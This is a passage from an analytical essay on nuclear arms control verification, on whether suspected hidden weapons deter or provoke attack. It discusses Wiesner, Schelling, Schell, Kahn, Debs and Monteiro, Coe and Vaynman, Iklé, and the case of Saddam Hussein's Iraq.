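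So the IAEA accepted an uncertainty of at least one bomb in a programme that was tiny compared with those of the established nuclear powers. Fetter thinks it could do so largely because South Africa had little reason to cheat. The country had no nuclear-armed enemy, and its government worried mainly about who would control the bombs during the move to majority rule.

A gap in the accounts makes a hidden bomb possible, but other governments may still think it very unlikely, which is a problem for the argument that suspicion steadies a treaty. Fetter hoped they would think it unlikely. He expected nuclear disarmament to become feasible only when small-scale cheating "no longer seems very likely or very important", but suspected cheating has to seem fairly likely and very important to deter.

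A country that its rivals distrust has the opposite problem. SIPRI points out that nobody can prove compliance to a government that presumes cheating, and compares this to Desdemona trying to convince Othello that she was faithful. Some suspicion between former enemies would probably survive any inspection.

### Hidden stockpiles in the early negotiations

American officials worried about secret bombs from the beginning. In early 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed giving all the dangerous plants to an international authority. It warned that if the plants were all in the United States, other countries would look for security in "secret atomic enterprises of their own". Its solution, as Ford (2010) describes in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, was to spread the plants among the main powers. A government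 that seized the plants on its territory would know that others could seize theirs and catch up.

Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, under which the United States would give up its bombs only as a working system of control took effect. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed banning the bomb first and working out the checks afterwards. The pamphlet *Arms Inspection* summarizes the long quarrel that followed in two slogans, "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control".

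By the spring of 1955 the two sides were surprisingly close to a disarmament agreement. Both proposed limiting the American, Soviet and Chinese armed forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and abolishing nuclear stocks once three-quarters of the conventional cuts were complete. Then the Western governments withdrew their proposal, because some American experts increasingly feared that nobody could solve the problem of hidden nuclear stockpiles. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, gave this account in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, and called the failure a great tragedy.

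In this case, the suspicion that a rival would hide weapons helped to prevent a treaty. But the American experts were asking whether it was safe to disarm, and the same fear might restrain a state that had already disarmed and was considering rearming. Nobody has been able to observe this, because the nuclear powers have never disarmed.

### Wiesner's curve

Wiesner wanted the two sides to disarm only as far as their inspectors could verify. By the estimates he had, physical measurements of past production would leave an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted each side to keep a small open force, at least at first, and tied its size to the number of missiles a rival might be able to hide. He wrote that "the better the inspection the smaller the deterrent force required to insure stability". Arms control writers call this relation the Wiesner curve, although his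 essay describes it in words.

To see the shape of the curve, suppose each side has the same number of permitted missiles in silos and wants about ten of them to survive an attack. The attacker fires all its missiles, permitted and hidden, and each has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

| Missiles a rival could hide | Permitted missiles each side needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 |
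| 50 | 44 |
| 500 | 164 |

In the third row, the attacker fires 94 missiles at 44 silos, three at a few silos and two at each of the rest, and about ten silos survive. Wiesner calculated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles to have a 90% chance of reducing a force of 200 buried missiles to ten. He thought that even modest inspection would detect a secret build-up that large.

This claim is weaker than the claim that a suspected breach can steady a treaty. Wiesner saw hidden weapons only as a danger and relied on open ones as insurance against them. He also suggested keeping surplus weapons in depots under international supervision, so that their owners could take them back if someone else's hidden weapons appeared.

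Still, his account of inspection helps explain why governments would suspect each other of hiding only a few weapons. He noted that inspectors can search places at random, because finding a single hidden missile exposes the cheating. If they search 5% of the possible hiding places, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 100 missiles hidden separately, but only a 23% chance of finding at least one of five. After good inspections, governments would be fairly sure that nobody had kept a large force, but unsure whether anyone had kept a handful of missiles.

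### How much cheating matters

How much a handful of weapons matters depends on how many other countries have. SIPRI discusses a proposed ban on making bomb material. The ban's backers would have called it adequately verifiable if inspectors could detect secret production equal to more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard would have let through 1% a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. SIPRI thought this would hardly upset the balance between the two superpowers, but would be very hard to explain to a suspicious public.

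Kahn had already concluded in 1960 that it might be dangerous to disarm too far. According to Ford, he reasoned that a country with a fairly large arsenal could cope with discovering a rival's secret cache, while a total ban would depend on nobody cheating.

A suspected hidden weapon adds more deterrence as arsenals shrink. Suppose a rival openly has 1,000 warheads and a potential attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 30%. The attacker is already deterred, so a rumour of 20 more warheads changes nothing. If the rival openly has none, the same rumour might raise the attacker's estimate from zero to 6%, which is just enough to deter it. Suspicion could therefore do most to steady a treaty at or near zero weapons, which is also where Kahn thought cheating would be most dangerous.

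In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a measure's effect on the risk of war has little to do with whether it means more weapons or fewer. He asked whether the two sides might even value some secrecy about weapons as "a form of mutually appreciated security", because it could protect both from a surprise attack.

He left the question open, and he seems to have been thinking about secrecy about where permitted weapons were located. One of his examples was an agreement not to watch each other's railway lines too closely, so that missiles moving along them would be hard to hit. Both sides would know those missiles existed. It's a much larger step to say that the two sides should welcome secrecy about whether a forbidden weapon exists.

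Schelling's best evidence that a limit can hold without proof of compliance was the pause in nuclear testing that had begun in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union had no written agreement and no right to inspect each other. Schelling thought both were probably complying, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise, because each expected the other to resume if it did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Each side's open ability to resume had probably helped sustain the pause for almost three years, but it did not prevent the Soviet tests.

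### Weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament activist, applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He proposed a treaty that would abolish them but let the former nuclear powers stay ready to rebuild them. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," he wrote. A state that broke the treaty by rearming would gain little, because its rivals would soon rearm too.

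Schell's proposal works without anyone suspecting a breach, because the treaty permits the preparations for rebuilding and every party knows about them. In the inequality, a hidden bomb raises p, the attacker's estimate of the risk, whereas the ability to rebuild mainly reduces G, the gain from breaking out. If a monopoly that lasts for years is worth 10, one that lasts for six weeks might be worth only 1.

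Schelling, Kenneth Waltz and Kahn all doubted that a world like this would be safe. Schelling expected that if war seemed likely, every government would assume the others were rushing to rebuild and would rush to do the same. Whoever finished first could threaten the rest or attack them before they caught up. He imagined many countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans", ready to strike each other's nuclear plants at short notice.

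Waltz, a political scientist best known for arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing, objected that one country's weapons factories can't deter another country from producing weapons. He thought only finished weapons deter. He also worried that an aggressor could seize something valuable, such as Hamburg, before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get the city back, and the threat might not be believable.

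Kahn worried most about a race that one side was winning. The leading side might persuade itself that destroying its rival before the balance of terror returned would do the world "a great public service". Critics of Schell's idea often compare this danger with 1914, when Germany felt it had to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising.

Other writers have tried to answer these objections. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on the subject, thought it highly unlikely that governments would plan to launch weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford doubts that written plans would matter much if the winner of the race could still destroy the loser's factories. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed protecting the factories by burying them. Ford replied that a country would have to protect everything it needed to build and fire a weapon, including its bomb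 material, missiles and communications, and that an enemy might need to destroy only one of these. Schell suggested missile defences to give the victim time, but a state that broke out of the treaty could have them too.

Ford defended a version of the idea for the Bush administration in 2007. In *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), a summary of his study, he concludes that the ability to build weapons can replace some existing weapons, probably more than it does now. A country that trusts its factories to build warheads when needed needs fewer spares. Ford leaves open whether this ability could replace all existing weapons.

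Hidden bombs would fill the gap that Waltz identified. If the winner of a race to rebuild thought the loser might have kept a few finished weapons, it could not be sure it had won. At a 7% risk of a nuclear reply, Kahn's public service would bring an expected loss of 14 against a gain of 10.

However, the state that starts the race may also have hidden weapons, which would give it a lead. Kahn expected both sides to hide some weapons "as a hedge against the other side doing so", and he called a disarmed world "hopelessly unstable" unless somebody found a reliable way to deal with hidden caches. He agreed that every state would suspect the others, but he didn't think this would keep the peace, partly because a cheater knows what it has hidden and can only guess what its rivals have.

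### When an unproved breach can deter

Until now p has combined the rival's belief that the weapon exists, here e, with the chance that its owner would use it, here u. A hidden weapon also has to survive a first strike, with a chance s, and its owner might use it even if the rival did nothing, with a chance w. The rival holds back when

$$(e \times s \times u - w) \times L > G$$

Suppose that e is 20%, s is 80%, u is 50% and w is zero. The risk is then 8% and the expected loss is 16, which is more than the gain of 10, so the suspicion deters. For this to happen, seven conditions have to hold:

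1. The belief is widespread. A treaty can fail if even one capable member is not worried. If most governments put e at 20%, but one trusts its spies and puts it at 5%, that government faces a risk of only 2% and an expected loss of 4, and it breaks out.

2. The belief reaches the leaders who decide. Intelligence analysts may think that a breach is quite likely while their president hears only that nobody has found evidence of one. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who argued that officials sometimes avoid finding violations because they don't want to face the choices that would follow. Kay's examples include the Allied inspectors who ignored German cheating after the First World War. A leader who has heard nothing puts e at zero, whatever the analysts think.

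3. The imagined weapon is terrible enough for a small probability to count. If the suspected breach is a few hundred extra tanks, L might be 15 instead of 200. The risk would then have to be above 67% to deter, and at that point the suspicion is close to certainty.

4. The rival thinks the weapon is usable and likely to survive a strike. Fetter notes that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value without tests and exercises, which might give them away, although the owner of a hidden bomb could deliver it by civilian aircraft or ship. If the rival thinks that the weapon has only a 25% chance of surviving, the expected loss falls from 16 to 5.

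5. No target is exposed to preventive attack. A finished bomb in an unknown basement gives a rival nothing to aim at. A state that is still making its first bomb needs plants, and rivals can often find them. Reactors give off a great deal of heat, and the gases from existing reprocessing plants are detectable thousands of kilometres away. A rival that bombs such a plant before there is a weapon has no nuclear reply to fear. Suspicion is therefore more likely to protect a former nuclear power that may have kept some old bombs than a state that may be building new ones.

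6. Proof is weak enough to hold off sanctions. In the earlier example, the violator faced an expected loss of 10 from an attack, and proof of the breach brought sanctions worth 30. If suspicion alone prevents the attack, the breach is worthwhile only if the chance of proof is below one in three, before counting the cost of the weapon. Inspections can even help a cheater. Fetter warns that if inspectors make several surprise visits and find nothing, the cheater can present this as evidence of its innocence.

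7. The suspected state looks content with the status quo. If its rivals think there is a 3% chance that it will use the weapon whatever they do, the expected loss from provoking it falls from 16 to 10. That only equals the gain, so the suspicion no longer deters.

Some of these conditions work against each other. A state that seems content also seems less likely to have cheated, which is the same trade-off Fuhrmann found between reassurance and doubt. If its good behaviour halves e to 10%, the expected loss falls to 8 and the suspicion stops deterring. South Africa after 1993 is an extreme case, because it seemed so harmless that few governments had reason to care about a missing bomb.

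The former nuclear superpowers would fit the conditions better. They have made so much bomb material that the accounts would leave room for hundreds of hidden weapons however well they behaved, so rivals could suspect them without thinking them aggressive. But Fetter expected confidence in disarmament to weaken whenever political relations soured, simply because a hidden stockpile would be possible. In a crisis, rivals might double e to 40%, raising the expected loss from 16 to 32. If they also came to think there was a 12% chance of the other side using its hidden weapons unprovoked, they would expect to lose 24 of those 32 units even if they did nothing. Only the remaining 8 would deter them, so the suspicion would fail in a crisis, when deterrence was most needed.

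## The case that a suspected breach brings attack or rearmament

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a weapon has to consider what the weapon could do later as well as today. The attacker in the running example has so far had only one reason to strike, a gain of 10. Suppose it also expects a fully armed rival to inflict losses of 60 on it over the coming years, by taking territory or scaring off its allies, and that an attack now would prevent this. Its gain from attacking rises to 70, so with L still at 200, only a belief above 35% deters it. The attacker now strikes at a 10% suspicion, which used to deter it because the expected loss of 20 exceeded the gain of 10.

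This attacker would have struck an unarmed rival too, so the suspicion only fails to protect the rival. Suspicion can also start a war that nobody otherwise wanted. For example, a government that has nothing to gain from conquest, and expects to lose 15 in money and lives if it attacks, leaves a rival alone when it has no suspicions. Then it comes to think there is a 50% chance that the rival is building a weapon that would eventually inflict a loss of 120, and a 10% chance that the rival already has one and would use it. Attacking now avoids an expected loss of 60 and brings an expected loss of 35 (15 from the attack itself and 20 from the chance that the rival uses its weapon), so a peaceful government has a reason to attack.

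The result depends on whether the government suspects a finished or an unfinished weapon. Suspecting a finished weapon raises p, because it could be used to retaliate, while suspecting an unfinished one raises G. If the government put the chance of a finished weapon at 50% and the chance of an unfinished one at 10%, attacking would prevent a loss of 12 and cause a loss of 115. So an unproved breach is more likely to deter if the suspected state leaves no target open to preventive attack.

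Waiting for better evidence can also make an attack too dangerous. If the government expects the chance of a finished weapon to rise from 10% to 30% within a year, an attack next year would cause an expected harm of 15 + 60 = 75 and would no longer be worthwhile. The government may therefore have to attack on poor evidence or not at all. But bombing often only delays a programme. If an attack now prevented only half of the future harm, it would prevent 30 and cause 35, and the government would hold back.

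### Attacks on states with nothing to hide

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro asked when a strong state would attack on suspicion alone, using the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an illustration. Many theorists had thought that a large and rapid shift in power was enough to cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that most such shifts come from a state's own decision to arm. If the strong state could see that decision immediately, its threat to attack would deter the weak state from arming, and there would be no war.

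If the weak state can hide its programme, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The strong state knows this, so a lack of evidence doesn't reassure it, and it may attack even if the weak state has no programme.

In a simplified version of their model, the weak state loses 10 units by running a programme and gains 60 if it succeeds. An attack does the weak state 100 units of damage and destroys any programme. The strong state loses 60 if the programme succeeds and 12 if it attacks. Its spies have a 20% chance of noticing a programme that exists, and they never report one that doesn't.

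If the strong state attacked only on evidence, the weak state would arm, because it would have an 80% chance of gaining 60 and a 20% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 18 after paying for the programme. But if the weak state were certain to arm, the strong state would always attack, and arming would be a waste of money. As in the ambiguity model, the equilibrium lies between these two cases. The strong state attacks 64% of the time when its spies have found nothing, which leaves the weak state with no net gain from arming. The weak state arms just often enough that the chance of a hidden programme is still 20% after a negative report, so the strong state expects to lose 12 by waiting, the same as it would lose by attacking.

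So 80% of the attacks it makes without evidence hit a state that has no programme. More generally, if *c* is what an attack costs the strong state and *h* is the harm it expects from the shift in power, it is willing to attack when its belief that a programme exists reaches

$$\frac{c}{h}$$

| Cost of attacking | Harm from the shift in power | Belief at which it will attack | Chance that an attack without evidence is a mistake |
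|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | 60 | 10% | 90% |
| 12 | 120 | 10% | 90% |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 60 | never | no attack |

The second row illustrates Debs and Monteiro's prediction that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. A strong state that can win with few losses will attack on weaker suspicion. If war would hurt the strong state more than the shift in power would, as in the last row, it accepts the new weapon even when it is sure the other state is arming.

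A larger shift makes war more likely in two ways. The strong state will attack on weaker suspicion, and the weak state gains more from arming. If the programme were worth 120 to the weak state instead of 60, the strong state would have to attack 87% of the time to make arming pointless. When the shift is small, the weak state may not think the programme is worth paying for.

Better intelligence can remove the problem even if it is imperfect. If the spies' chance of noticing a programme rises above about 31%, the weak state loses by starting one even if the strong state never attacks without evidence. The strong state can then wait for evidence before attacking.

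The model leaves out sanctions and other responses short of war. It also assumes that the strong state judges *c* and *h* correctly, though a government can easily underestimate the cost of a war. But the biggest omission seems to be that an innocent state in the model has no way to show its innocence. A state facing a 64% chance of attack has a strong reason to invite inspectors in.

### Why innocent states keep inspectors out

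Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how the base is laid out and guarded, which would help their governments attack it. The more an inspection reassures the inspecting side, the more it may expose the inspected side. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. For a deal between the two to work, monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

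Suppose a state has a 15% chance of detecting cheating with its own satellites and spies, and needs a 40% chance to deter it. Inspections can raise the chance, but every 10 percentage points they add also give the state military information worth 4, and it would break the deal if it held information worth more than 12. Inspections can then raise the chance to at most 45%, so a deal is possible. If every 10 points give information worth 6 instead, the limit is 35% and no deal is possible, because inspections strict enough to deter cheating would also give the state enough information to make it break the deal.

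Coe and Vaynman show that if even perfect inspections didn't weaken the inspected state, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because a deal would save both sides the cost of arming. Their result adds to Debs and Monteiro's argument by explaining why the uncertainty that leads to war persists when the weak state could let inspectors in.

It also means that refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. In the version of the model without a deal, the weak state stays closed even though everyone already expects it to arm. Coe and Vaynman note in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it does so only to protect its position in a conflict. A state that isn't arming can have the same motive.

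A government can become far too suspicious if it misjudges how often innocent states refuse inspections. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion, and the suspected state refuses inspections, as every guilty state would. If 80% of innocent states would also refuse, then by Bayes' rule its suspicion should rise only to about 12%. If it wrongly thinks that only 10% of innocent states would refuse, its suspicion rises to about 53%. In the Debs and Monteiro example, the strong state was willing to attack at 20%.

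### How rare arms control is

The evidence that this trade-off matters is mostly historical. Coe and Vaynman begin by noting that states mostly arm without any agreed limits. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. They then examine Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

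Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to count because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces, and Britain refused them.

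Britain didn't want inspections to reveal its military weakness. The Admiralty reported in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and the government feared that inspections would show France that the promise was worthless. Britain therefore had a reason to avoid inspections even though it may have been complying with any limit that France could have wanted.

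The superpowers faced the same problem later. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would reveal more American secrets. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a disarmament conference in 1962 that "secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible". The pamphlet *Arms Inspection*, which quotes him, observes that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, so the Soviet Union would have given up more by accepting inspection.

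Agreements became possible when monitoring became less intrusive. According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, but similar talks a few years later succeeded because satellites could by then count missile silos. In the early 1980s, in the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile plants at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides later agreed that American inspectors would watch only one production plant, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

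This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped what governments were willing to sign. It is less clear how much of the world's arming it explains. The 40% is the share of spending that took place during these three contests, and some of that spending would probably have happened anyway. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, or to leaders who thought their country could win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a leader who wants superiority should prefer it at the lowest cost.

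One suggestion is for an outside body to inspect on behalf of both sides and report only whether each is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out of its teams. Better sensors would also help, because satellites can observe a state without its permission.

### Detection without a response

A violator may face no consequences even if inspectors catch it. Fred Iklé (1960), in the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the argument in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between restoring the military balance and punishing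 the violator.

Suppose a state would gain 20 if it cheats undetected, and has a 50% chance of being caught. If its rivals respond only by building the weapons they would have had without the treaty, it ends up where it started if caught. Iklé summed up this bet from the cheat's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The state's expected gain is 10, so it cheats. If its rivals also build enough to leave it 30 worse off than when it started, it expects to lose 5, so it complies.

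But that holds only if punishment reliably follows detection. If the rivals punish only half of the violations they detect, the cheat has a 75% chance of gaining 20 and a 25% chance of losing 30, for an expected gain of 7.5. With these numbers, the rivals must punish more than 80% of the violations they detect to deter cheating.

Iklé doubted that an injured country would respond to a violation. He thought that people around the world would soon forget the violation and that the injured country might not want to endanger other policies it cared about more. Deterring violations also required what he called a "double sacrifice", since the injured country had to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race. Meanwhile, the violator could look for ways to discourage or absorb the response.

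### Believed but unproved

Deciding how to respond is harder when governments believe a treaty has been breached but can't prove it. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) criticises the habit of talking as if inspectors either detect a violation or don't. Evidence varies in strength, and two governments can reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

For example, suppose satellite pictures show something that is four times as likely if a state is cheating as if it is complying. A distrustful government that had put the chance of cheating at 40% should raise its estimate to about 73%. A friendlier government that started at 5% should raise its estimate to about 17%. The first will probably call for sanctions and the second for more evidence, though both have weighed the pictures correctly.

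O'Neill also found that better verification can leave governments less certain. If inspections are known to be good, a rival is less likely to cheat, so an observer who sees something suspicious may reasonably suspect that the instruments are wrong. He didn't think this was a reason to prefer worse inspections, because the uncertainty comes from good inspections deterring cheating.

Roberts adds that governments that don't want to impose penalties find it more convenient to argue about the evidence. Governments far from the suspected state may also not feel threatened. He observed in 2001 that East Asian countries had shown little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern countries little interest in North Korea's. As a result, governments often fail to agree on a penalty.

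Punishing suspicion without waiting for proof can backfire. Lippitz and Strait (1989) explain why in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. A state deciding whether to cheat considers both that it may get away with cheating and that it may be falsely accused even if it complies.

In a numerical example of the model, undetected cheating is worth 1 to the state, compliance that others accept 0.7, cheating that others punish 0.2, and being falsely accused 0. The inspecting side chooses how much evidence it needs before it responds.

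| Evidence needed | Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an innocent state | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain proof | 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Strong evidence | 50% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mere suspicion | 60% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The state complies only in the middle row. If the inspecting side insists on near-certain proof, the state cheats because it is unlikely to be punished. The state also cheats if the inspecting side acts on mere suspicion, because it expects to be punished even if it complies and might as well have the weapon.

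When governments can't agree on a response, each may quietly protect itself. Roberts worried that states would publicly profess loyalty to a treaty while secretly developing weapons as a hedge. Lippitz and Strait also mention small violations that a state might commit as a precaution in case the other side abandons the treaty.

Suspicion can lead a party to rearm even if every party would prefer that everyone complied. Suppose a party loses 30 if it complies while its rival secretly arms, 4 if it secretly arms while its rival complies, and 10 if both secretly arm. If it believes there is a 10% chance that its rival is arming, its expected loss is 3 from complying and 4.6 from arming, so it complies. At 20%, the expected losses are 6 and 5.2, so it arms. The switch comes at about 17%.

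Common knowledge makes this worse. If each party knows that the other's suspicion has reached 20%, it should expect the other to hedge. Its own suspicion should then rise well above 20%, which gives it a stronger reason to cheat. Both may end up breaking a treaty that neither wanted to break.

A government can also answer a suspected breach openly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organisation, lists breaching another arms control limit in retaliation as one possible response, alongside sanctions, diplomatic pressure and doing nothing. From an open response, the other side at least learns what it has to lose. Roberts thought a treaty that had weakened in substance but not in appearance was especially worrying, because the major powers would make little effort to save it. Weapons could then spread quickly after a triggering event, since many states would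 already have done the preliminary work.

### When a small breach is tolerable

Defenders of arms control reply that most breaches are too small to be worth a war or an arms race. In the foreword to its study of verification by the physicist Krass, SIPRI calls total certainty unobtainable and asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations all wanted verification that would let them respond in time to any militarily significant cheating. The Reagan administration demanded strict compliance with every provision. O'Neill preferred the older standard because it concerns the consequences of cheating, while Reagan's concerned how certain the inspecting government felt.

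The preventive-attack calculation supports him when arsenals are large. In the earlier example, a rumour of 20 hidden warheads added nothing to deterrence when the rival openly had 1,000. The rumour also gives the other side little reason to attack. The 20 warheads might add 1 to the future harm it expects, which raises its gain from attacking from 10 to 11, but attacking would still bring an expected loss of 60 from the known arsenal. If the treaty had banned all nuclear weapons, the same 20 warheads could add 60 to the expected harm instead of 1.

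Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less intrusive inspection than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance less. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security easier to manage, and suspicion may never grow strong enough to matter.

The reply is weaker for treaties with many members, since a breach that hardly affects a superpower may threaten the violator's neighbours. It also had critics in the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that the missile talks of the 1970s had relaxed verification standards, partly on the assumption that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. Iklé's argument gives that complaint some support, because a violator that gets away with a small breach learns something about how its rivals will respond to a larger one.

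Negotiators also cannot know in advance which breaches will stay small. *Arms Inspection* warned in 1962 that new technology might change which materials have the greatest military potential, and that methods of concealment would keep competing with methods of detection. A treaty may therefore allow for a margin of cheating that is harmless when the parties sign it but dangerous twenty years later.

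## Does suspicion prevent attack? Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The same suspicion can deter one government and lead another to attack. Suppose two governments both think there is a 30% chance that a third country has hidden weapons in breach of a treaty. One is a neighbour that would gain 10 by invading but lose 100 if the country had the weapons and used them. Its expected loss of 30 is larger than the gain, so it doesn't invade. The other is a distant power whose cities the weapons can't reach. It would lose 12 by attacking, but it expects to lose 60 over the coming years if the weapons are real and nobody removes them. Its expected loss from waiting is 18, so it attacks.

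Iraq before 2003 looks a lot like this example, because Iran didn't invade and the United States did. People who think doubt deters and people who think it provokes can therefore both cite the Iraqi case. But the example leaves out almost everything else leaders consider when deciding whether to go to war, and in the real cases those other factors often mattered more than the suspected weapon.

### Baghdad, 1991

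When an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, nobody doubted that Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons. His army had used them for years against Iran and in 1988 against Iraqi Kurds. It was less clear whether he had nuclear or biological weapons. According to Fuhrmann, General Schwarzkopf feared that Iraq might already have a nuclear device. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, a study of the war, reports that General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried particularly about a biological attack, and Schwarzkopf about a chemical barrage against his troops' flanking attack.

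These fears did not stop the coalition from attacking. It prepared for heavy losses by shipping in 63 mobile field hospitals and 18,000 hospital beds, then began bombing Iraq on 17 January and sent in ground troops in February. But the fears may have affected its decision to halt after freeing Kuwait, which left Saddam in power. He concluded that his weapons had saved him, and *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* considers it likely that the weapons weighed heavily in that decision.

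President Bush and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, gave other reasons for not going on to Baghdad in their 1998 memoir. Doing so would have gone beyond what the UN had authorised, broken up the coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country. Those reasons would have applied even if Iraq had had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If weapons did influence the decision, Iraq's well-known chemical arsenal probably counted for more than a nuclear device that few people thought existed.

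Saddam kept secret a standing order to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so the order could not have influenced anyone he wanted to deter. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) reports that Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors they had sent 75 "special warheads" for missiles to four sites, and that field commanders had authority to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. It is a chapter of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the team under Charles Duelfer that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Saddam did tell the former British prime minister Edward Heath in October 1990 that he would have to use chemical and biological weapons if his enemies used atomic ones.

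Western intelligence had also put the chance of an Iraqi bomb too low. Kenneth Pollack, a CIA analyst at the time, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the agency's technical experts thought Saddam was much further from a bomb than inspectors found he had been after the war. How close he had come is still disputed. *Iraq and Its Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Garamone, 2003), a Pentagon article from the month before the invasion, said he had been months away, while Duelfer's team said a few years. Either way, foreign governments suspected Iraq least when it had the most to hide. After that surprise, analysts were probably more willing to assume the worst.

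### A country that hid its compliance

The ceasefire required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sanctions would continue until it did. Saddam at first tried to keep some of them. When the inspectors caught his officials lying, he had most of the remaining weapons destroyed in secret, without any documentation, and then challenged the inspectors to prove that he still had some. This account comes from Samuel Helfont, a historian who works on captured Iraqi records, in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (War on the Rocks, 2023).

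Iraq then had a true claim that it couldn't prove. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and that year Iraq admitted to an offensive germ weapons programme that it had hidden since the war. By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material. But in its final report, the UN commission responsible for the other weapons had "no confidence" that all the biological agents were gone, according to *Beware of Dog*, an essay on Saddam's bluffing. In his interviews with the FBI after his capture, Saddam counted the unsupervised destruction of weapons among his mistakes (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*).

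Iraq was an unusual case of secret breach because it cheated early, later mostly complied, and hid its compliance nearly as well as it had hidden the weapons. Kenneth Adelman, President Reagan's arms control director, called Saddam a "clandestine complier" in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nuclear Bluffers* (2004) and suggested, half seriously, that Saddam had invented a nuclear strategy for countries that can't afford centrifuges.

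### Whom was Saddam trying to fool?

Duelfer's team thought Saddam wanted to deter Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and he planned to get the sanctions lifted and then rebuild his weapons. In the meantime, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he thought that the UN's failure to clear Iraq "gave pause to Iran". RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the US Senate that many senior Iraqi officers had been unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had forbidden weapons.

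The interviews with the FBI seemed to confirm this. In June 2004 Saddam told the agent George Piro that the Iranian threat was "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors back in, according to notes quoted by The Spokesman-Review. He also thought that Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies", the Mail & Guardian reported. When the transcripts came out in 2009, newspapers presented them as the solution to the puzzle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009), for instance, says that Saddam encouraged the belief in his weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran.

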